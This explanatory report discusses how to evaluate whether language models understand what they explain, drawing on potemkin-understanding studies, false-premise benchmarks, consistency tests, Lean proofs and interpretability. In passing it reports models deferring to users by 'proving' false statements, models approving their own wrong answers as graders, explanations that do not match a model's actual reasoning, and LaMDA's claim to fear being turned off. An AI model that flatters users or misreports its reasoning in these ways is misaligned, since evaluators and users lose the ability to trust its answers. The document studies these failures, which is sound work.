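Suppose that people misunderstood haikus in only two ways, by expecting eight syllables in the middle line or by counting any three-line poem as a haiku. An examiner could then show them a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables. Anyone with either misunderstanding would accept it, so everyone who rejected it would understand haikus. Suppose also that a model counts syllables perfectly except in poems that mention snow. No person misunderstands haikus this way, so no examiner would think to test for it. The model would reject the examiner's poem and pass the exam, but it would still miscount syllables in poems that mention snow.

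So a keystone designed for people is a valid test of models only if every way a model might misunderstand the concept is also a way people might. When a model answers a keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues say it has *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

A question meant to test understanding can fail to do so when a machine answers it, as happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge. In this test of common sense, a program had to work out what a pronoun referred to. If a tree falls on a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof, but if she has to get "it" removed, "it" is the tree. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* explains that a language model can choose correctly without the knowledge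 of trees and roofs that the question seems to require. Its training text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so it can answer from the words alone.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose definitions as their keystones because we trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%).

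Each model then had to use the concepts it had correctly defined. It had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it did or did not count as an example. An editing task might be to fill in the missing words of a haiku.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong | Range of reported rates across models |
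|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 27% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing texts | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The first row needs some care. Recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1. Recognition therefore looks like the models' worst task when it was actually the one on which they made the fewest mistakes. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for the overall rate, but the seven models' rates in it still average 0.55.)

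The best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues concerns rhyme. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line ABAB poem with the last word of the third line missing. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it does not. The other two lines ended in "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the model chose a word that sounded like the wrong pair.

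The explanation of ABAB is true, unlike most in this report. The example shows that even a true explanation may not let an evaluator predict what a model will do next.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that used a concept wrongly might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who gives every haiku eight syllables in the middle line. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The score was the rate of disagreement, again doubled so that guessing would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning that it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

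They also designed a more general test that needs no human graders. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and whenever a model answered one correctly, they asked it to write five more about the same concept. The model answered its own questions and then graded the answers in a fresh prompt. To catch models that mark every answer correct, the researchers also had the model write slightly wrong answers and grade those.

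The model Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but when it graded that answer, it marked it wrong.

The average score was 0.62, which means models disagreed with the intended grade about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. A conflict between the two steps means the model made a mistake in one of them, but the method misses every case in which a model approves its own wrong answer.

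The score is a lower bound on mistakes, but not every mistake is a misunderstanding. A model may understand what a cousin is and still miscount generations. A model asked to write a slightly wrong answer may accidentally write a right one. A correct answer to a single multiple-choice question also doesn't establish understanding, since someone who knows nothing will often guess it. o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about examples, yet it did worse on this test than GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.46, where higher is worse), so the two tests evidently don't measure the same thing.

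### Are definitions really keystones?

The main benchmark has a similar problem. A student who memorises a textbook without understanding it will do best on definitions. If such students exist, a correct definition isn't enough to show that a person understands a concept either.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection. They note that we might not trust a student who could state the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it a few times. So they repeated the analysis with stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct judgements about examples. This only modestly improved the models' results on further examples. That result is their best evidence, and it suggests that the problem isn't just that definitions are too easy.

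But they didn't give the same tasks to people. They offer examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the cat sitting "soft" is a fair example. People may make some of the other mistakes, though. Their standard for defining a Shakespearean sonnet includes iambic pentameter, and plenty of people who could meet that standard would write a line that breaks the meter. Without a human failure rate, we can't tell how much of the 40% is specific to machines.

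Some of the concepts also lack clear boundaries. To test models on psychological biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had behavioural scientists label them. Whether a post shows a particular bias is often a matter of opinion, so a model that disagrees with the label may not have misunderstood the concept.

These objections weaken the failure rates as evidence about understanding, but they do less to justify using definitions as a test. Whatever the reason, models that defined a concept correctly got between a quarter and two-fifths of the follow-up tasks wrong.

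### Is there anything behind the front?

Queloz and Beckmann think "potemkin" is the wrong name for the rhyme case because it implies that no understanding lies behind the explanation. GPT-4o explained the ABAB scheme and also recognised that its own word didn't rhyme. They see a model as many partly separate mechanisms, so on their view GPT-4o may have understood ABAB in a way that governed its explanation but not its poem.

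Some models do fail at a task even though they contain mechanisms that could do it reliably. Queloz and Beckmann describe language models that failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. But nobody has done this for GPT-4o in the cat example, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that its behaviour can't show whether the right mechanism was overridden, misapplied, inactive or missing.

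An easier way to look for hidden understanding is to give a model a hint and see whether it improves. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) did this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, using stories about what people know. For example, Anna might buy a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, and the model could be asked separately whether she knows the milk is sour and whether she will pour it into her tea. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. When the researchers reminded it of the character's state of mind, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%.

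Saxena and colleagues take this to show that some failures are recoverable, though they note that it doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The improvement is also less impressive than it sounds, because each question had two possible answers and random guessing would have scored 50%. Before the reminder, something was misleading the model, perhaps its own knowledge about the milk, and afterwards it did only somewhat better than chance.

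When the researchers showed Llama worked examples instead, its predictions improved to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging the characters' behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had simply brought out a single hidden understanding of Anna, we would expect both scores to rise.

The distinction between "potemkin" and "present but not in control" matters less to an evaluator than to a philosopher. It affects how a developer should fix the model, but not whether someone who has read only the definition should trust the poem.

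### Newer models

The potemkin benchmark tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates don't describe the models people use now. The newer evidence comes from different tests.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of the 12 tests, a model had to produce something with a particular property and then judge whether the result had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the rewritten question. Some models answered the original question correctly, rewrote it successfully and then failed to choose "none of the above".

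Mancoridis and Hitzig scored agreement on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the ten models, agreement was 0.89 when a model had to give an example of a concept and 0.67 when it had to give a non-example. These scores can't show how much models have improved since the earlier test, in which GPT-4o contradicted itself a third of the time, because the concepts and prompts had changed. Even GPT-4o agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of the new tests.

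Other recent results vary from model to model. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) compares the plausibility of models' causal explanations for what a picture shows with the models' ability to set out the chain of causes. The gap was 0.313 for the open model Qwen3-VL, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had none. According to the paper, some models may just be bad at the required format.

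A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 worked through chains of logical operations, some of which were newly invented. In 17 of its 19 errors, every step of the reasoning was right and only the final answer was wrong. An examiner who graded only the reasoning would have missed these 17 errors, even though they would have misled a user who relied on the answers.

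Mancoridis and Hitzig's most surprising result is that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions. They estimate that a model that was 0.1 more self-consistent had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

With only ten models, the result could easily be a coincidence of which ones Mancoridis and Hitzig chose, although it is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Within any one model, consistency about a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The result may also reflect a tendency of some models to approve whatever they have written, which would make them look consistent and let their mistakes through. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. Still, one would expect this result if coherence and truth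 were as loosely connected in models as in the story about the arsonist. It gives no reason to choose a medical model just because the model never contradicts itself.

### How explanations sway the people who read them

An evaluator also has to judge the explanation, and people are not very good at this.

People don't seem to be good at judging even their own understanding. In an experiment published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants rated themselves lower after writing out a full explanation of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

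This experiment supports using exams to test people's understanding, because trying to explain how a toilet works exposes what a person doesn't understand, both to her and to anyone reading. But the test works because people who don't understand toilets find it hard to write about them. A language model can write about them fluently even if it couldn't work out why a particular toilet won't stop running.

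Readers judge an answer partly by how its explanation looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and they were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence.

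A longer explanation could be better evidence of understanding, because a false one has more chances to contradict itself as it gets longer, but only if the reader checks for contradictions.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Hallucinations* that fluent text encourages people to accept it by quick intuition. They offer no measurements but describe an extreme case. After long conversations with Google's language model LaMDA, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, came to believe its claims that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. LaMDA's account of itself was coherent, and his sympathetic replies kept the conversation going in the same direction. Neither of them did anything that could have shown the account to be false.

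### Models as graders

People are also slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one model to grade another's explanations, or even its own. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's grading, even after hundreds of answers, but the model may have too much knowledge to grade well.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot errors that researchers had introduced into definitions. One definition described a backup component that takes over when a failure occurs, but the researchers had removed the words "in a primary element", so it no longer specified what had to fail. GPT-5.2 restated the definition in its reasoning with the missing condition included, then marked the altered version correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same with a definition of how computers load pages of memory.

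In the models' defense, these are among the hardest definitions in the study, because the researchers were looking for ones that defeated every model. A sensible reader also fills in small gaps, and most engineers would know which component was meant. But a grader who fills in the gaps is assessing her own understanding instead of the model's.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found a similar weakness when models judged their own explanations. In one test, a model had to write a wrong answer with a wrong explanation, and its later judgement usually agreed (0.79 on the scale where guessing scores 0). Agreement was lower for right answers with wrong explanations (0.58) and no better than chance for right answers with incomplete explanations.

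Incomplete explanations can be harmful. When Mancoridis and Hitzig left out the test for them, the link between consistency and medical mistakes became much weaker. They give the example of triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Models often gave correct advice but left out the warning signs that mean the patient should go to hospital. Nothing in such advice is false or incoherent, so a grader who looks for contradictions will pass it.

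### What a coherent explanation is worth as evidence

An evaluator can calculate how much they learn from the coherence of an explanation. As an invented example, suppose a model produces 1,000 explanations, 600 of them are true, and 98% of the true ones are coherent. How much the evaluator learns then depends on how many of the 400 false explanations are also coherent.

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
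|---|---|---|
| 600 true explanations | 588 | 12 |
| 400 false explanations, if 90% are coherent | 360 | 40 |
| 400 false explanations, if 30% are coherent | 120 | 280 |

If 90% of the false explanations are coherent, there are 948 coherent explanations altogether, and 588 of them are true. The chance that a coherent explanation is true is therefore

588 / (588 + 360) = 62%

Before reading it, the evaluator would have said 60%. If only 30% of the false explanations were coherent, the same calculation would give 588 / (588 + 120), or 83%.

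The 30% case is closer to an oral exam, in which pupils who don't understand tend to give muddled explanations. Examiners have learned from experience that a coherent explanation is a good sign that a pupil understands. They would be wrong to assume the same of a model that rarely gives muddled explanations. In the experiment on compiler settings, Chacón Sartori treated every explanation as coherent, but only 41% were right. If they were all coherent, he could not use coherence to tell the right explanations from the wrong ones.

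Incoherence is much more informative than coherence. In the 90% case, 12 of the 52 incoherent explanations are true, so an evaluator who finds a contradiction should lower her estimate from 60% to 23%. So it is reasonable to fail a model for an incoherent explanation while giving it very little credit for a coherent one.

The calculation so far concerns only whether the explanation is true, and GPT-4o's explanation of ABAB was true. Suppose that a model which explains something correctly can also use it 60% of the time, roughly the rate at which the models in the potemkin benchmark wrote correct examples, and that coherence is no further evidence of whether it can. The chance that the explanation is true and the model can use it is then 60% of 60%, or 36%, before the evaluator reads the explanation, and 37% after she reads it and finds it perfectly coherent.

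## How can an evaluation tell a coherent explanation from a true one?

If a model rarely contradicts itself, an evaluator learns very little from the coherence of its explanations and has to test something else. Suppose a model explains that ice floats because of trapped air. As water freezes, the air dissolved in it comes out as bubbles, which make ice cubes cloudy. Air is much lighter than water, and things with air inside them, such as life jackets, float.

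These facts are all true and fit together well, but they aren't why ice floats. Ice floats because its molecules form an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room than the same molecules do in liquid water. Even with no air in it, ice has a density of about 0.917 grams per cubic centimetre, against 1.000 for water. Bartenders make clear ice by freezing water slowly from one side, which pushes the air out. This ice would sink if the model's explanation were right, but it floats like any other ice.

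### Stating the claim precisely

It would be unfair to conclude from this one mistake that the model doesn't understand physics. Chen and colleagues propose five steps for making a more exact claim:

1. Name the system. A model on its own, the same model with web search, and the model with a person guiding it are different systems. With web search, the model might just copy the correct explanation.
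2. Name the target. "Why ice floats in water" is much narrower than "buoyancy" or "physics".
3. Choose an account of understanding, model-based or ability-based, and decide whether the system's history or experience matters too.
4. Check that the evidence suits that account and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the system or the target.
5. State whether the system understands the target.

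Most of the difficulty is in checking the evidence. A quiz about floating objects directly samples an ability but gives only indirect evidence of what the model represents internally.

Identifying the system being evaluated can also be difficult. Some commercial products send different questions to different models without telling the user, so an outsider can make claims only about the product rather than about a particular model.

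For the ice example, the evaluator might conclude, "Without web search, this model can predict whether common solids float in water, but it gives the wrong reason why ice floats." This is more modest than a claim about whether the model understands physics, but someone else could check it.

### Asking for an explanation of something false

In April 2025, people found that if they typed an invented idiom into Google, its AI summary would often explain it. For example, "You can't lick a badger twice" supposedly meant that you can't trick someone a second time, which is a good explanation of a saying that nobody had ever used.

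False-premise tests check whether a model objects when told to explain or prove something untrue or meaningless. One such test, BullshitBench, has 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, according to the website of Arena, a company that compares language models. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes a question about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings came from the font weight of its invoices, and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

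In the second version of the test, from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and the older GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. Models often did worse on the test when they were allowed to reason for longer. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

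These percentages partly measure the style of a model's response. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique by Ashita Orbis, argues that the benchmark rewards models for refusing to engage, which is different from recognising that a question is nonsense. A model might get only partial credit for pointing out that fonts don't affect earnings and then offering a sensible way to analyse the earnings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers.

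Results are clearer in mathematics, where a false statement is definitely false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 problems from that year's competitions to make them false but plausible, then asked 11 models to prove them. One problem originally asked for all the functions that satisfy a certain equation. Only the function that is always zero satisfies it, but the altered problem asked for a proof that another one does. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

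DeepSeek-V3.1 solved nearly half of the original problems, so it was not especially bad at mathematics. When the researchers told it to check each statement before trying to prove it, its rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points. So it could often find the mistake but didn't normally check for it.

Petrov and colleagues think that models give false proofs largely because they defer to the user. As evidence, they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. This shows that the instruction decided which side the model argued for, but not that the model knew which side was right, because a model that didn't know could behave the same way.

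The newest models are much better at this. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a harder test called BrokenArXiv, which uses claims that recent research papers have refuted. A model gets three points for identifying the claim as false, two for admitting that it can't prove it, one for quietly proving something else, and none for claiming a proof. They also test models on research questions that have a definite answer. These are some of the scores for October 2026:

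| Model | False claims | Questions with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| *Admitting every time that it can't prove the claim* | *66.7%* | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% | 83.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon answers research questions better than Claude Opus 5.5, but on the false claims it scored lower than it would have by giving up every time. Anyone who judged it by its correct answers would trust its proofs too much.

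GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August version and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it couldn't find a proof. This makes the model far safer to use, but in those 91 responses it avoided giving a false explanation without showing that it knew the statement was false.

A false-premise test should also include some true premises, because a model that rejected everything would otherwise get full marks. The question "Why does ice sink in water?" has a false premise, but it would be a poor test of the model with the trapped-air explanation, which would object that ice floats. "Why does clear ice sink in water?" is much better, because the model's explanation implies that clear ice sinks.

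### Asking what would happen if things were different

A what-if question works in the same way. Grimm and Woodward both connect understanding with being able to answer such questions, so the answers are good evidence on most ability-based accounts. But they can expose a false explanation only where it makes a different prediction from the true one:

| Change | If trapped air makes ice float | If the lattice makes ice float | What happens |
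|---|---|---|---|
| Use sea water | Floats | Floats | Floats |
| Use ice with no air in it | Sinks | Floats | Floats, with 8% above the surface |
| Use pure alcohol (density 0.79) | Probably floats | Sinks | Sinks |
| Freeze airless water in a full, sealed glass bottle | Bottle survives | Bottle cracks | Bottle cracks |

Asking only about sea water would not help an evaluator tell which explanation was right. The alcohol question is less decisive than the ones about airless ice and water, because the trapped-air explanation doesn't specify how light the ice is. Vague explanations are generally hard to disprove, so it helps to ask for a number. If air were the only thing making ice lighter than water, it would have to fill about 8% of the ice, or 2.5 millilitres of a 30-millilitre cube, but ice-cold water can hold only about 3% of its volume in dissolved air.

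The model could also adjust its explanation to fit the result after learning it. It might claim that clear ice still contains air, spread too finely to see. The adjusted explanation would still be coherent, so the evaluator should ask for the prediction before revealing the result.

Suppose the model attributes ice's buoyancy to trapped air, then correctly predicts that airless ice floats. The prediction contradicts the explanation, but it also shows that the model has learned something the explanation gets wrong, perhaps by recalling a separate fact about clear ice. The evaluator should therefore ask about airless ice both in the same conversation as the explanation and in a new one. If the model predicts sinking only after giving the explanation, the explanation is causing the error. If it predicts sinking both times, the error probably isn't limited to the explanation.

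Well-known what-if questions have the same weakness as LOOK-UP's table of falling times, because the model may have seen the answers. Researchers therefore change a familiar rule. Science News describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where 10 comes right after 8. In base nine, 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six, so the sum is eighty-one, which is written as 100. GPT-4 did better than chance at such sums but much worse than at ordinary arithmetic. The method is still useful, although GPT-4 is long out of date.

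To test explanations of floating, an evaluator could invent a solid with a density of 0.95, fill 4% of its volume with air bubbles, and put it in a liquid with a density of 0.93. The bubbles lower the solid's density to about 0.91, so it floats. Without them it would sink, so trapped air is the reason it floats. A model that had only learned to say "lattice" instead of "air" would get this wrong.

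When nobody knows the answer to a what-if question, the evaluator has to make the change and measure the result, as Chacón Sartori did with the compiler settings. This takes more work, but the model can't have memorised the result.

### Asking again in other words

A model may correctly explain why ice floats, then say that trapped air makes it float when asked again. One correct answer doesn't rule out this inconsistency, so evaluators repeat questions and vary the wording.

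*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 sets, each with four questions that need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times in a row.

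This standard is strict. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary score on that question is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those answers leave out the wrong one, so the chance that four answers chosen at random are all correct is 33%.

| Model | One answer | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
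| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on single answers but average only 86% when they have to be right every time.

That doesn't make them less reliable than people. The human volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, but they answered only one question from each set of 16. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time, if the answers were independent. Real people's mistakes probably aren't independent, but the comparison suggests that 86% is quite good. The researchers had also chosen questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

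The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the totals. When one of the 12 best models failed a set, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. A model that lacked the skill altogether should have failed more of them. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, this looks more like a weak hold on a good understanding than a shallow understanding. Still, many of the mistakes were stable, since about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

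In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving a riddle's textbook solution even though a detail had been changed. A model that says an ice cube floats in a glass of pure alcohol may be making the same kind of mistake.

Kelly and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 35% of the time with little reasoning and 68% of the time with the most. Evaluators should therefore report the reasoning setting with the model's name, since a user who chooses a lower setting may get much less reliable answers.

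These researchers knew the correct answers. Without them, repeated questions measure only whether a model's answers are consistent. In 2024, researchers found that some models that had correctly judged whether one sentence implied another changed up to 58% of their decisions when the second sentence was slightly reworded. But a model that blamed trapped air however the question was worded would pass a consistency test with a false explanation.

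### Checking the explanation against something else

The surest way to check whether an explanation is true is to compare it with evidence that doesn't depend on the model. This is easy for ice, because one can weigh a clear piece, or melt a cloudy cube under water and catch the air. A second language model is a poorer check, because it may have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

Mathematics has the strictest outside check available. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

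On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the logic.

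Few explanations are checked as thoroughly as this proof, yet it explains almost nothing to people. Alpöge released no written version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says one would run to 60,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks, which the proof passed, and began a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

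On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written 940 pages on the Riemann Hypothesis without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People can rely on Alpöge's proof without being able to read it, but they can't rely on Masullo's argument, which they can read.

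Whether Claude understands why the Riemann hypothesis is true is a separate question. By Chen and colleagues' steps, the system that found the proof was Claude with Alpöge guiding it and Lean checking the results, so Claude doesn't get all the credit. Someone with an ability-based account should still give that system a great deal of credit, because nobody could find a proof like this by luck. But a proof can establish that something is true without making it clear why. Mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand configurations, and many of them felt they understood little more afterwards. An examiner could test Claude's understanding by asking which ideas are most important to the proof, or where it would fail if one assumption changed, since Lean's check doesn't answer either question.

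In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports that many mathematicians feel that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse proxy now that machines can produce them without that understanding. He would like mathematicians to give academic credit for good explanations as well as for proofs.

A formal check can also mislead people about the explanation that comes with it. When a model translates a written argument into Lean, the Lean proof may be valid but work differently from the original. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result OpenAI had announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A reader who saw that the Lean code had passed might reasonably, but wrongly, think someone had checked the written argument.

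Lean can't help much outside mathematics. It could confirm that if ice floats only because of trapped air, then ice without air sinks. That inference is valid, but the premise is false, and somebody has to test a piece of ice to find that out.

### Looking inside the model

Someone with a model-based account will want to know whether the model represents ice as an open lattice and uses that representation to answer. Researchers could look for internal signals for "bubbles" and "lattice" while the model explains why ice floats, then suppress each in turn, as they did with the signal for preeclampsia. If suppressing "bubbles" made the model predict that ice sinks, that would be good evidence that it was relying on the false explanation, and more direct evidence than any questioning could provide.

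Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model's record of past success can't replace this kind of evidence. A doctor with a puzzling patient may know that a model diagnosed 95% of test cases correctly, but she needs to know whether to trust it about this patient. She can't just check its record on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is asking the model to identify.

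This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but doing so is still hard. Chen and colleagues warn that current methods work only under limited conditions and often rely on correlations. The model might also contain a signal for "lattice" that it doesn't use. Tracing even a short prompt is slow, and companies don't let most outsiders inspect their leading models.

For now, inspection is most useful when a model's behaviour leaves a specific question unanswered. An evaluator who knows that a model predicts correctly for sea water but not for clear ice can ask researchers to look for one particular mistake. Asking them whether the model understands physics would be too broad for them to know where to start.

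### Four scores instead of one

Since none of these tests covers everything, an evaluator should report several results rather than a single mark for understanding. Chacón Sartori already separates coherence, grounding and practical success. Adding faithfulness gives four scores:

| Score | What it measures | How to test it with the ice example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the parts of the explanation fit together | Ask follow-up questions in one conversation and look for contradictions |
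| Truth | Whether the stated cause is the real one | Compare it with measurements, such as the density of clear ice |
| Use | Whether the model can answer new questions about the target | Ask what-if questions, several times and in different words |
| Faithfulness | Whether the explanation matches what produced the model's answer | Change the stated cause and see whether the answer changes, and inspect the model where possible |

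One question can count towards two scores in opposite directions. If the model blames trapped air and predicts that airless ice will sink, it loses a mark for use, because airless ice floats. But it gains one for faithfulness, because its answer depends on air, just as its explanation implies. (As with Claude's account of carrying the 1, this shows only what the answer depends on.)

Averaging the scores would hide the differences that matter. Suppose that two models get these results, each out of 1:

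| | Coherence | Truth | Use | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which blames trapped air | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Model B, which describes the lattice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

Model A relies on a false explanation, which still gives the right answer to many questions about ice. Model B has a true explanation but hardly uses it, like GPT-4o with its ABAB poem. A teacher who wants a paragraph for a textbook should choose Model B. A developer who wants to improve the models could try correcting Model A's belief about air, but would need to teach Model B to apply the explanation it already has.

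The evaluator should also publish how many questions she asked, how often the model gave the same answer, and whether it had web search. A truth score of 1.0 for a single explanation of ice means only that the model was right once.

Many users don't need all four scores. A novelist who wants an alchemist to sound convincing only needs the explanation to be coherent. A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in her own work needs to know that it's true, and she can wait for the explanation. An engineer who wants faster software can measure the speed and ignore the model's explanation about cache misses, at least until the improvements stop and she has to decide what to try next.

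Faithfulness matters most when people want to know why a model made a particular decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan and gives the applicant's income as the reason, an auditor needs to find out whether income made the difference or whether the model would have rejected anyone from that neighbourhood. A true and coherent explanation of why low incomes make loans risky wouldn't settle this. The doctor with the puzzling patient has the hardest case, because she needs both a true diagnosis and a model that can work out what it implies for treatment. If she mentioned her own suspicion in the prompt, she also needs to know whether the model based its diagnosis on the symptoms or on what she suspected.
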